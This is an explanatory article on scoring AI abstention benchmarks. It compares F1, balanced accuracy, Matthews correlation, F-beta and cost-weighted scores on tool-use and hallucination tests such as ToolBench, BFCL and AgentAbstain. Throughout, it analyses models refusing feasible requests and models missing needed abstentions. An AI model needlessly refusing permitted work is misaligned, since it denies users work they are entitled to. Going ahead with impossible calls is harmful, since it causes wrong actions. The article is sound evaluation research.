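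The problem also appears in tests without tools. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which the model should abstain on some questions because they have no correct option. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol scored 29.1% for accuracy on the questions it answered, close to the 30.3% and 30.6% of two Gemini models. But it abstained on only 1.1% of all questions, far less often than they did. If half the questions had no correct option, it abstained on at most 2.2% of those.

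### How well people do

A model's score is easier to interpret next to a human one. Yang and colleagues divided 180 API-Bank items, half of them feasible, among nine people, who were each paid $10 to answer 20. Their accuracy was 81.11% and their F1 was 80.00%.

These scores correspond to 146 correct answers, and the recovery formula splits them as follows:

| | Person answers No | Person answers Yes | Total |
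|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible item | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| Feasible item | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | 180 |

The participants therefore missed about a quarter of the infeasible items and refused 13% of the feasible ones. They also leaned towards Yes, but only slightly, so their accuracy and F1 are almost equal.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, evaluators should report how many people took part in a human baseline, how they were recruited and how uncertain the result is. Yang and colleagues describe the first two. As a rough estimate of the third, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 86% if all 180 answers were independent.

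But the answers came from only nine people, and a careless or confused participant could get many of their 20 questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with a similar problem, in which a test contains groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups can make the standard error more than three times as large. For the human baseline, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between one person's answers would increase the variance by a factor of

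1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

This raises the standard error from 2.9 to 4.1 percentage points. With only nine people, the 95% interval around 81% is then roughly 72% to 90%. This wider range is only a rough guide, because the correlation is an assumption and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for error bars become unreliable below a few hundred data points.

GPT-4o scored 88.29% on the API-Bank items with a missing detail. That is above the narrower interval but inside the wider one, so the human baseline does not establish that GPT-4o is better at the task than people. Nine people answered 20 questions each, which makes exactly 180 answers and suggests that only one person saw each item. If so, we cannot tell from the results whether a wrong answer came from a difficult item, a careless participant or a faulty label.

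The baseline also provides little evidence of how people would do on ToolBench. According to Yang and colleagues, ToolBench's real-world API descriptions often contain unnecessary information or omit essential details, which could confuse people as well as models. GPT-4's 57% on ToolBench therefore cannot be compared directly with the participants' 81% on API-Bank.

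## Which answer should be the positive class, and what does F1 miss?

F1 depends on which answer the evaluator treats as positive. On the ToolBench items with a deleted detail, GPT-4's F1 is 27% with No as the positive class. With Yes as the positive class, it is 70% for exactly the same answers. To see why, let E be the total number of errors. Then

F1 for No = 2 × correct No answers / (2 × correct No answers + E)

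F1 for Yes = 2 × correct Yes answers / (2 × correct Yes answers + E)

Swapping the classes turns false positives into false negatives and the other way round, but F1 weights the two equally, so E stays the same. The only difference is which correct answers enter the formula. GPT-4 made 332 errors and gave 62 correct No answers and 379 correct Yes answers, so its two scores are

124 / (124 + 332) = 27.2%

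758 / (758 + 332) = 69.5%

In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) call this asymmetry a problem when both kinds of error are serious, as in telling benign tumours from malignant ones.

### The case for No

The analogy with medical tests is one reason to make No the positive class, but a better reason is that F1 tends to be higher for models that lean towards the positive answer. On a balanced test, a model that always gives the positive answer has 100% recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 66.7%, while a model that always gives the other answer has an F1 of zero. Evaluators should therefore choose the answer that models don't give by default as the positive class. On the ToolBench items with a deleted detail, nine of the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested leaned towards Yes, so No is the better choice.

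*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a well-known test of object hallucination, in which an image model reports things that are not in the picture. POPE shows the model an image and asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" A hallucination is therefore a Yes when the correct answer is No, just like a missed abstention. But POPE makes the opposite choice, taking Yes as the positive class, and uses F1 as its main score.

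Li and colleagues asked six questions about each of 500 images, and half of the questions were about absent objects. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside objects in the image, such as a keyboard when the image shows a laptop. The last column below gives the F1 that each model would have with No as the positive class, calculated from the published scores.

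| Model | Accuracy | Yes-ratio | F1 for Yes | F1 for No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.00% | 100.00% | 66.67% | 0% |
| LLaVA | 50.77% | 99.10% | 66.98% | 3.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.67% | 98.67% | 66.82% | 3.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.60% | 66.67% | 71.37% | 59.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 74.37% | 68.97% | 78.45% | 68.4% |

MultiModal-GPT answered Yes to every question, so it wrongly said that every absent object it was asked about was present. Its F1 is only 12 points below the best model's when Yes is the positive class, but the gap is 68 points when No is the positive class.

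The high floor also affects another of the paper's results. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the question in four wordings and got F1 scores between 66.67% and 68.65%. They took this small spread as evidence that POPE is more stable than a caption-based measure. However, answering Yes every time also scores 66.67%, and all four scores are within two points of that. A model that says Yes to almost everything will have a stable F1 under any wording.

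Li and colleagues guarded against misreading by also printing the yes-ratio, and they pointed out that three of the models answered Yes nearly every time. POPE is still in use, and not everyone follows this practice. *TGIF* (2026) lists the yes-ratio among its scores, whereas *Beyond Logits* (2026) lists only accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Leaving it out does little harm if precision and recall are both there, because on a balanced test with Yes as the positive class

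yes-ratio = recall / (2 × precision)

For InstructBLIP, this gives 93.33 / (2 × 67.67) = 69.0%, which matches the table. A reader who has only the F1 cannot do this calculation.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Choosing No has the opposite weakness, which is that F1 is generous to a model that refuses too much. If a model answers No to everything, it catches all the infeasible items, and its precision equals the infeasible share p. Its abstention F1 is then

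2p / (1 + p)

On a balanced test, this is 66.7%. Any model that scores less would have done better on F1 by refusing every request.

This happened to GPT-4 on the ToolBench items with a swapped tool. The accuracies in Yang and colleagues' paper are consistent with a test of 910 items, and the table below assumes 455 infeasible and 455 feasible items. If the true split differs by an item or two, GPT-4's very small number of false abstentions changes by the same amount.

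| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 | Always No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions (of 455) | 416 | 205 | 455 |
| Missed abstentions (of 455) | 39 | 250 | 0 |
| False abstentions (of 455) | 210 | 2 | 455 |
| Accuracy | 72.64% | 72.31% | 50.00% |
| Abstention F1 | 76.97% | 61.93% | 66.67% |

Llama and GPT-4 differ in accuracy by only three items, but they make very different errors. Llama caught 91% of the infeasible requests but refused 46% of the feasible ones. GPT-4 refused almost none of the feasible requests but missed more than half of the infeasible ones. Llama's F1 is 15 points higher than GPT-4's, which is lower than that of a useless model.

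Llama's lead in abstention F1 is weak evidence that it is better at the task. The two models made almost the same number of errors, 249 and 252, so their F1 scores differ almost entirely because Llama gave more correct No answers. It also gave fewer correct Yes answers, which this F1 doesn't count. With Yes as the positive class, GPT-4 leads by 78.2% to 66.3%. On a balanced test, any model with an accuracy of about 72.5% must have an abstention F1 between roughly 62% and 78%, depending on how often it answers No. Llama is near the top of that range and GPT-4 is near the bottom.

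The better model depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Llama missed 211 fewer abstentions than GPT-4 but made 208 more false ones. If infeasible requests were as common in use as in this test, Llama would be the better choice whenever a missed abstention does more harm than a false one.

### Why refusing more can raise F1

Lipton and colleagues worked out when a classifier that wants the highest possible F1 should give the positive answer. Suppose that a test has a infeasible items and that the model answers No to c items, t of them correctly. F1 can then be written as

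F1 = 2t / (a + c)

Now change one answer from Yes to No, on an item that has a probability q of being infeasible. On average, the numerator goes up by 2q, while the denominator goes up by 1. The fraction as a whole rises if 2q is larger than the current F1, or in other words if

q > F1 / 2

Lipton and colleagues prove that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach. To maximise F1, a model whose best F1 is 80% should answer No whenever the chance that the request is infeasible is at least 40%. To maximise accuracy, it should answer No only when that chance is above 50%. Because F1 cannot exceed 100%, the F1 threshold is never higher than 50%, and it falls as the model gets worse. A model that cannot tell feasible requests from infeasible ones should answer No to every question to maximise F1, whatever share of the requests is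 infeasible.

GPT-4, for example, answered Yes on 703 of the items with a swapped tool, and 250 of those (36%) were infeasible. That share is higher than 31%, which is half of its F1, so changing some of its Yes answers to No at random would have raised its expected F1. Changing half of its Yes answers would have raised F1 from 62% to about 65% but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 61%.

The threshold also depends on the other items in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier should label an item positive at a probability of only 10% if every other item is less likely to be positive. If all the others are at 50%, the same item needs a probability of more than a third. This makes little sense for tool calls, because whether an assistant should go ahead with one customer's payment doesn't depend on how doubtful other customers' requests are.

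A developer who uses abstention F1 to choose between prompts, training runs or cut-offs may unintentionally adjust the threshold in this way, especially if the model is weak. A language model that answers one question at a time does not make this adjustment itself. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar effect in software that tags biomedical articles from a set of 26,853 labels. When the software had lost the information it needed to predict a rare label, maximising the average F1 over labels led it to assign that label often.

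### Scores that treat both answers alike

Several other scores do not require a positive class, because swapping Yes and No does not change them. The table compares them with F1 for the same three sets of answers. It also includes F-beta, a version of F1 with adjustable weights, again with No as the positive class.

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 | Always No |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for No | 77.0% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
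| F1 for Yes | 66.3% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.6% | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Macro F1, average of the two F1 scores | 71.6% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| Macro F1, from average precision and recall | 74.5% | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0 |
| F-beta with β = 2 | 85.0% | 50.6% | 83.3% |
| F-beta with β = 0.5 | 70.3% | 79.9% | 55.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of infeasible and feasible items that the model gets right. With R as the abstention recall and F as the false-abstention rate, it is

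(R + 1 − F) / 2

Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy on a balanced test, so it gives the same near tie. Its advantage is that always saying No, always saying Yes and flipping a coin all score 50%, however many infeasible items the test contains. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) checked common metrics for five desirable properties, including a known baseline for guessing and independence from how common each class is. Balanced accuracy, which Opitz calls macro recall, had all five. But it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes.

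Opitz also describes a variant that uses the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two shares. It penalises models whose two shares are far apart, so Llama scores 70.2%, GPT-4 scores 67.0%, and always refusing scores zero. An evaluator who wants to discourage both extremes might prefer it, though it too can give the same value to models with opposite faults.

Macro F1 gives equal weight to the Yes and No classes, but the name covers two different formulas, as Opitz and Burst point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019). The first averages the two classes' F1 scores. The second averages precision and recall separately across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. The first formula puts Llama ahead of GPT-4 by 1.6 points, while the second puts GPT-4 ahead by 2.3 points.

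Opitz and Burst prove that calculating F1 from average precision and recall never gives a lower score than averaging the F1 scores of each class, and that it can give a score up to 50 points higher. The gap is large when most of a classifier's errors go in one direction. In one of their examples, a classifier gets only 200 of 10,200 items right and makes all its errors in the same direction. The average of its F1 scores is 2%, but the F1 calculated from average precision and recall is 50.5%. They therefore recommend averaging the F1 scores, or at least stating which formula was used.

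Opitz cites a team in a 2023 research competition that, because of this confusion, developed its model using one formula without knowing that the organisers ranked entries by the other. Opitz also found that about three quarters of 42 papers describing such competitions gave no reason for their choice of score or cited only custom.

### The Matthews correlation and its critics

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely a model's answers go along with the labels. It is 1 if every answer is right, 0 on average for a coin flip, and −1 if every answer is wrong. With No as the positive class, TP stands for correct abstentions, TN for correct Yes answers, FP for false abstentions and FN for missed abstentions:

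MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For a model that always gives the same answer, the formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) gives zero divided by zero. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) sets the value to 0 in this case.

They argue that the Matthews correlation should replace accuracy and F1 in all binary classification, because it is high only when a model does well on both classes. In one of their examples, a classifier behaves like a model that refuses too much. It correctly labels 47 of 50 sick patients but only 5 of 50 healthy people. Its F1 is 0.66, which might look respectable, but its Matthews correlation is 0.07. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) shows that an F1 of 0.5 can occur with a Matthews correlation of either 0 or about 0.44. *ESR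 Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, also favors the Matthews correlation over F1, partly because swapping the classes does not change it.

The Matthews correlation certainly exposes constant refusal. It is less clear that it ranks Llama and GPT-4 fairly. On a balanced test, if s is the share of No answers, the formula simplifies to

MCC = (R − F) / (2√(s(1 − s)))

The numerator of the Matthews correlation is slightly larger for Llama, at 0.453 against 0.446 for GPT-4. The denominator is largest when a model answers Yes and No equally often, and shrinks as the answers become more lopsided. Llama answered No to 69% of the items, for a denominator of 0.927, while GPT-4 answered No to only 23%, for a denominator of 0.838. GPT-4 therefore leads only because its answers are more lopsided. Opitz criticises the Matthews correlation more generally for favouring classifiers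 with uneven answers, whatever the true mix of classes.

There is a reasonable defence of this behaviour. The square of the Matthews correlation equals R − F multiplied by

precision for No + precision for Yes − 1

This expression measures how much a user can trust the model's answers, and it comes to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.53 for Llama. GPT-4's No answers were right 205 times out of 207, while Llama's were right only two thirds of the time. A developer who wants every refusal to be justified may consider GPT-4's higher score fair, but one who mainly wants to stop impossible calls will not.

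Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, make the same case against balanced accuracy. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, sums up the argument by saying that a high Matthews correlation guarantees high recall and precision for both classes, whereas a high F1 guarantees high values for only two of these four rates. This guarantee is of limited use for middling values like 0.49 and 0.53. Llama and GPT-4 are each weak on two of the four rates, and the coefficient does not show which two.

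Foody objects that even a high Matthews correlation proves nothing if the labels are wrong on the same items as the model. In a simulation, a classifier no better than a coin flip got a relatively high Matthews correlation when 30% of the labels were wrong and the label errors coincided with its own. On a balanced test of 100 items, a coin flip produces about 25 items in each of the four cells. Suppose that 15 of the missed abstentions and 15 of the false abstentions have wrong labels that happen to agree with the model. The test then records 80 correct answers and 20 errors, which gives a Matthews correlation of 0.6. Accuracy also rises, from 50% to 80%, so the objection is no reason to go back to accuracy. Both scores call for caution when one language model writes the labels and a closely related one takes the test, because the two may share mistakes.

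The Matthews correlation also changes with the share of positive items. *Mind your prevalence!* gives an example in which a model's accuracy rises from 68% to 71% on positive items and from 85% to 89% on negative items. Balanced accuracy would therefore rise, but the Matthews correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.38 because the share of positive items has gone from 60% to 90%.

### Giving the two errors different weights

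All the scores so far have fixed weights, but an evaluator may know that one error is worse than the other. F-beta allows for this by counting each missed abstention β² times as heavily as a false one:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 1, this is F1. With β = 2, a missed abstention counts four times as much as a false one, and Llama scores 85% to GPT-4's 51%. With β = 0.5, a missed abstention counts a quarter as much as a false one, and GPT-4 scores 80% to Llama's 70%. The ranking reverses at a β of about 0.66.

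F-beta has the same blind spot as F1, since it too leaves out correct Yes answers. Always answering No earns

(1 + β²)p / (1 + β²p)

On a balanced test with β = 2, a model that always refuses scores 83.3%, less than two points below Llama. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) shows that the best threshold for the positive answer is never above 1 / (1 + β²), so a high β encourages refusal. With β = 2, a model should refuse any request with more than a one in five chance of being infeasible to get the highest score, and the best threshold may be lower still.

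It is simpler to weight each error by how bad it is and add up the results. If a missed abstention counts four times as much as a false one, Llama's errors total 4 × 39 + 210 = 366 and GPT-4's total 4 × 250 + 2 = 1,002. Constant refusal scores 455. Llama is still the best of the three, but its advantage over constant refusal is now clear. The weights are also easier to debate than a value of β, because a developer can ask how many needless refusals would be as bad as one wrong refund.

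### Which scores need a companion

Models that behave differently can score similarly on any of these metrics, but one or two more numbers are usually enough to tell them apart.

| Score | What it can hide | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or balanced accuracy | Which kind of error the model makes | Abstention recall and false-abstention rate |
| F1 for No | Refusal of feasible requests | False-abstention rate and the always-No score |
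| F1 for Yes | Failure to abstain | Abstention recall or yes-ratio |
| Macro F1 | Which formula is behind it, and the direction of the errors | The formula and the F1 for each class |
| F-beta | Refusal of feasible requests, if No is positive | The reason for β and the always-No score |
| Matthews correlation | The direction of the errors and the effect of the mix of items | Abstention recall, false-abstention rate and infeasible share |

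Abstention recall and the false-abstention rate appear repeatedly because every other score in the table can be calculated from them and the number of items of each kind. Opitz likewise recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes. Sensitivity (d') is meant to separate a model's ability to recognise infeasible requests from its general readiness to say No, which neither rate can do alone.

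## How many infeasible items should the test contain?

Test designers choose what share of items is infeasible, and this choice can change a model's F1 by 60 points even when the model stays the same. The table shows how a hypothetical model that abstains on 80% of infeasible requests (its abstention recall) and 10% of feasible ones (its false-abstention rate) would score on three tests that differ only in their infeasible share.

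| | 50% infeasible | 10% infeasible | 2% infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-abstention rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% | 89.8% |
| Precision of No answers | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| Abstention F1 | 84% | 59% | 24% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy of always answering Yes | 50% | 90% | 98% |

Accuracy rises slightly because the model gets 90% of feasible items right but only 80% of infeasible ones, so a larger share of feasible items moves the average towards 90%. F1 falls because false abstentions make up more of the No answers. If 2% of 1,000 requests are infeasible, the model catches 16 of those 20 but also refuses 98 of the 980 feasible requests, so only 16 of its 114 No answers are correct. The resulting F1 of 24% is low, but always answering No would score only 4% on the same test.

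As infeasible items become rarer, a model that always answers Yes overtakes this one on accuracy. It trails by 35 points on the balanced test but leads by one point at 10% and by eight at 2%. With R for abstention recall and F for the false-abstention rate, the two models tie at an infeasible share of

F / (R + F) = 0.10 / 0.90 = 11.1%

Below that share, the model's false abstentions outnumber its correct ones.

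Recall and the false-abstention rate stay the same when the share of infeasible items changes, because each covers only one kind of item. If the builder adds 900 feasible items, the model will refuse about 90 of them, so the false-abstention rate remains 10%. Recall cannot change, because the infeasible items and the model's answers to them stay the same. This holds only if the new items are about as hard as the old ones. Adding near misses would lower recall whatever the share of infeasible items.

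### Adjusting the scores to real use

Since the two rates do not depend on the share, a developer can measure them on a balanced test and then calculate how the model would do in actual use. Let w be the share of real requests that the tools cannot satisfy. Then

accuracy in use = w × R + (1 − w) × (1 − F)

precision in use = w × R / (w × R + (1 − w) × F)

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 were almost tied on the balanced ToolBench items with a swapped tool, but Llama refused far more feasible requests. If only 5% of real requests were infeasible, GPT-4's accuracy would rise to 97%, while Llama's would drop to 56% and fewer than one in ten of its refusals would be justified.

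A developer can also give the two errors different costs. If M is the cost of a missed abstention and K is the cost of a false one, the expected cost per request is

w × (1 − R) × M + (1 − w) × F × K

Suppose that 2% of requests to a refund tool are infeasible, that a wrong refund costs $100 and that a needless refusal costs $2. For the model with 80% recall and a 10% false-abstention rate, the costs per request are:

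| | The model | Always Yes | Always No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed abstentions | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0 |
| False abstentions | $0.20 | $0 | $1.96 |
| Total | $0.60 | $2.00 | $1.96 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 98% | 2% |

The model is eight points less accurate than always answering Yes, yet its errors cost less than a third as much. For a weather lookup where both errors cost 10 cents, the ranking reverses, and always answering Yes costs 0.2 cents per request to the model's 1 cent. At a 2% share, the model is worth using only if a missed abstention costs at least

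(1 − w) × F / (w × R) = 0.098 / 0.016 ≈ 6

times as much as a false one. The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. If 5% of requests are infeasible, Llama is a better choice than GPT-4 only when a missed abstention does at least about 19 times as much harm as a false one.

If a model can give a reliable probability x that a request is infeasible, the costs also determine when it should refuse. Going ahead has an expected cost of x × M and refusing has one of (1 − x) × K, so refusing is cheaper when

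x > K / (M + K)

For the refund tool, this is about 2%. Unlike the threshold that maximises F1, this one depends only on the two costs.

Developers can estimate w by labelling a random sample of logged requests. The costs are usually harder to estimate, except when the only harm is wasted computation. On infeasible tasks, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens (the word fragments that models process) when it stopped early and about 6,000 when it carried on until the task failed. Across the nine models, failing used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. If w or the costs are uncertain, calculating the result for a range of values is better than relying on one guess.

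### A sentence-rewriting test that a constant answer almost won

The problem of a rare class also arises outside tool use. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) trained models to rewrite a Wikipedia sentence so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "their" with the name of a football team. The model first had to decide whether this was feasible, because some sentences, such as one in the middle of a story, depend too heavily on what comes before them.

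Choi and colleagues deliberately selected sentences that were mostly easy to rewrite, and people labelled only about 12% of the evaluation set infeasible. Always answering "feasible" would therefore be 88% accurate, three points above the 85% agreement among the human annotators. The best model, T5-11B, reached 89%. Choi and colleagues compared this with the human figure and took it as confirmation that pre-trained language models are strong classifiers, but it is only about one point better than always answering "feasible".

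Choi and colleagues also report how often T5-11B, a smaller model called T5-Base and the annotators answered "infeasible", which is enough to separate the two kinds of error. If s is the share of "infeasible" answers, p the share of "infeasible" labels and A the accuracy, then the correct "infeasible" answers make up

(p + s − (1 − A)) / 2

of the total. The last two columns below come from this formula. Because the published figures are rounded, the recall could be off by about five points either way.

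| | Answers "infeasible" | Accuracy | Recall on infeasible | Feasible wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "feasible" | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| T5-11B | 5% | 89% | about 25% | about 2% |
| T5-Base | 20% | 77% | about 38% | about 18% |
| Human annotators | 12% | 85% | about 38% | about 9% |

T5-11B had the highest accuracy mainly because it rarely answered "infeasible". The annotators and T5-Base both recognised more of the infeasible sentences than T5-11B did, although T5-Base's accuracy was 12 points lower. No model or annotator could have scored 100%, because each answer was compared with the labels of several annotators who often disagreed.

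### A combined score that favours stopping

Infeasible items can also be too common, in which case constant refusal does well. Cheng and colleagues combined both kinds of task in a Feasibility-Aware Success Score (FASS). An agent earns a point for stopping at an infeasible task or for completing a feasible one, and nothing otherwise. If p is the infeasible share, this works out as

FASS = p × (share of infeasible tasks stopped) + (1 − p) × (share of feasible tasks completed)

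In Cheng and colleagues' work, p depends on how many infeasible tasks FeasiGen produced by removing critical tools. It ranges from 23% for BFCL to 47% for API-Bank, and they did not choose it to match real use.

The τ-bench part has 107 infeasible tasks and 165 feasible ones. An agent that stopped at every task without reading it would score

107 / (107 + 165) = 39.3%

None of the nine models scored that high when working alone. GPT-5.5 came closest with 37.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was last with 10.7%. GPT-5.5 fell only six tasks short, which is within sampling error. It is therefore not clearly worse than an agent that always stops, but its score is also no evidence that it can judge feasibility.

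These scores are low mainly because the feasible tasks in τ-bench are hard. Even the best model completed only a quarter of them. An agent that rightly goes ahead and then makes a mistake gets no more credit than one that refuses. FASS therefore measures judgement and skill together, and readers cannot calculate the false-abstention rate from it. On the other three collections, where models completed more of the feasible tasks, an agent that always stopped would have beaten only Qwen3.5-9B on API-Bank.

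Changing p can also change the ranking. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 stopped at 64.5% of the infeasible tasks and completed 19.4% of the feasible ones, while Qwen3.5-397B stopped at 32.7% and completed 25.5%. GPT-5.5 leads by nine points overall because 39% of the tasks are infeasible. If fewer than about 16% were infeasible, Qwen would lead.

Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs of models, with a planner that works out the steps and an executor that carries them out. They ran the pairs only on the infeasible tasks and, for the feasible ones, used the executor's success rate when it worked alone, so a planner wasn't penalized for stopping needlessly. The highest τ-bench score, 51.1%, went to a pair in which Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-5.5 executed. This pair stopped at all 107 infeasible tasks, but a planner that stopped at every task, feasible or not, would have received the same score. The pairs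 averaged 62% to 68% over the four collections, compared with 47% to 61% for single models, but the comparison is unfair until someone also runs the pairs on feasible tasks.

### How BFCL weights abstention

Patil and colleagues include the ability to abstain among the skills that BFCL evaluates. BFCL sets the weight of each group of tasks directly, so the number of items in a group does not determine its influence on the overall score. V4 is the newest version listed in Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation for the benchmark's own software, which had a release in March 2026. That page does not give the weights, but EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate toolkit that runs the October 2025 release, does:

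| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agentic tasks (web search and memory) | 40% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 30% |
| Live (single requests contributed by users) | 10% |
| Non-live (other single requests) | 10% |
| Hallucination (irrelevance items) | 10% |

The 240 original irrelevance items and 884 user-contributed ones make up 22% of the 5,106 items that EvalScope counts, but only 10% of the overall score. In EvalScope's sample run, with ten items per category, qwen-plus scored 95% on irrelevance and 52.1% overall. If it had failed every irrelevance item, its overall score would have been 42.6%.

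The Hallucination score is an abstention recall, since the model should not call a tool on any item in the group. A model that never called a tool would get full marks on it but lose many marks elsewhere. BFCL also has 16 "live relevance" items on which the model should call a tool, but these do not count towards the overall score.

The irrelevance score therefore needs to be read alongside the scores for the other groups. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, one fine-tuned model gained 7 points on the original irrelevance items but lost 57 points on non-live calls. The irrelevance score alone would make this look like progress. Under BFCL's weights, the loss lowers the overall score by 5.7 points, while the gain raises it by less than one.

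The multi-turn group gives abstention less weight than its contents suggest. Half of its 800 conversations contain a turn where a function or a value is missing, so the model should ask for it or hold back. But Liu and Han found that the scorer skips that turn and judges the conversation on the others. A model can guess the missing value and still pass if the remaining turns go well. The 10% for irrelevance is therefore the only part of the overall score that directly measures whether a model withholds a call it should not make.

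### Matched pairs

If every infeasible item has a feasible twin, the test is balanced, and the evaluator can also calculate paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. Liu and colleagues use paired accuracy as the main score for AgentAbstain.

A model that always answers Yes gets every infeasible version wrong, and one that always answers No gets every feasible version wrong, so both score 0%. A model might instead ignore the content and answer No at random with probability x. It is then right on the infeasible version with probability x and on the feasible version with probability 1 − x. The chance of being right on both is

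x × (1 − x)

This is largest, at 25%, when x = 50%. By comparison, all three strategies have an accuracy of 50% on a balanced test.

Recall (R) and the false-abstention rate (F) limit paired accuracy. The model with 80% recall and a 10% false-abstention rate is wrong on the infeasible version in 20% of pairs and on the feasible version in 10%. If these errors never occur in the same pair, its paired accuracy is 70%, or R − F. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 80%. An overlap means the model answered No to the feasible version and Yes to the infeasible one. A model whose answers depend on the content of the items should rarely make both errors in the same pair, so paired accuracy is more likely to be close to R − F.

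The AgentAbstain results fit this expectation. If success on one version of a task were independent of success on the other, the 17 models' average pass rates on the two kinds of task would give a paired accuracy of about 47.6%. The actual average was 45.7%. Within pairs, the correlation between the two successes averaged −0.10 and was negative for 15 of the 17 models. One likely reason is that some requests look so straightforward that a model goes ahead with both versions, which is correct for only one of them.

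Paired accuracy doesn't show which way a model errs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 make different errors but scored 59.5% and 59.4%. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often a model correctly abstains on the infeasible version of a task when it passed the feasible version. Claude scored 77.6% on this measure and Gemini scored 65.7%. The measure is useful for agents because it excludes tasks the model could not have done anyway. A developer still needs the two separate rates to calculate expected costs.

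### Sample size

The uncertainty in abstention recall depends on the number of infeasible items, however many feasible ones the test contains. For a recall r measured on n infeasible items, the Wilson interval, which Cheng and colleagues used when checking their labels, is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a model catches 60% of the infeasible items, the interval narrows as follows:

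| Infeasible items | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |

If a model catches 60 of 100 infeasible items, its true catch rate may be as low as half or higher than two thirds. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many items.

A test should not simply copy the share of infeasible items found in real use, because it may then contain too few to measure recall precisely. If 2% of real requests are infeasible, a matching test of 1,000 items contains only 20 infeasible ones. A model that catches 16 of them has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 500 infeasible items and the same measured recall, the range would be 76% to 83%, and the developer could still weight the results to match the 2% share afterwards.

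An even split is a good default, but the best split depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The split that estimates the expected cost most precisely has a number of infeasible items proportional to w × M × √(R(1 − R)) and a number of feasible items proportional to (1 − w) × K × √(F(1 − F)). This makes 58% of the items infeasible for the refund tool, but less than 3% for the weather lookup, because missed abstentions there contribute so little to the total cost. With so few infeasible items, the weather test would estimate the total cost well but provide almost no information about recall.

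Ruling out rare but serious errors takes the largest samples. The planner and executor that stopped at all 107 infeasible τ-bench tasks may still miss some infeasible requests in use. If a system makes no errors on n items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which is 2.8% for 107 items. To show with the same confidence that a system with a payment tool misses fewer than one in 1,000 infeasible requests, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 infeasible items and find no misses.

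### Resampling pairs

For scores whose margin of error has no simple formula, evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw a new test of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. They recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

If the items come in pairs, the evaluator should draw whole pairs, because the two versions share nearly all their text and the model's answers to them are related. Drawing single items ignores this relationship. For accuracy on a balanced test, the resulting interval is too narrow if a model tends to get both versions right or both wrong, and too wide if success on one version tends to go with failure on the other. With a correlation of −0.10, as in AgentAbstain, the interval is only about 5% too wide. With a correlation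 of +0.3, the true interval would be about 14% wider than the one from single items.

For paired accuracy, each pair gives only one result. AgentAbstain has 526 tasks but 263 pairs, so the margin of error around a score of 59.5% is about 6 points. Treating the tasks as 526 separate results would wrongly give about 4 points. Likewise, if a request has one altered copy with a swapped tool and another with a missing detail, the evaluator should sample the request and all its copies as one unit.

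To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same drawn pairs for both, so that a draw with many hard requests affects them equally. When Liu and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the 95% interval for the difference in paired accuracy ran from −7.2 to +5.5 points. With 263 pairs, the benchmark could miss a real difference of several points. They also ran each task only once per model, so the interval does not separate the effect of task choice from chance variation between runs.

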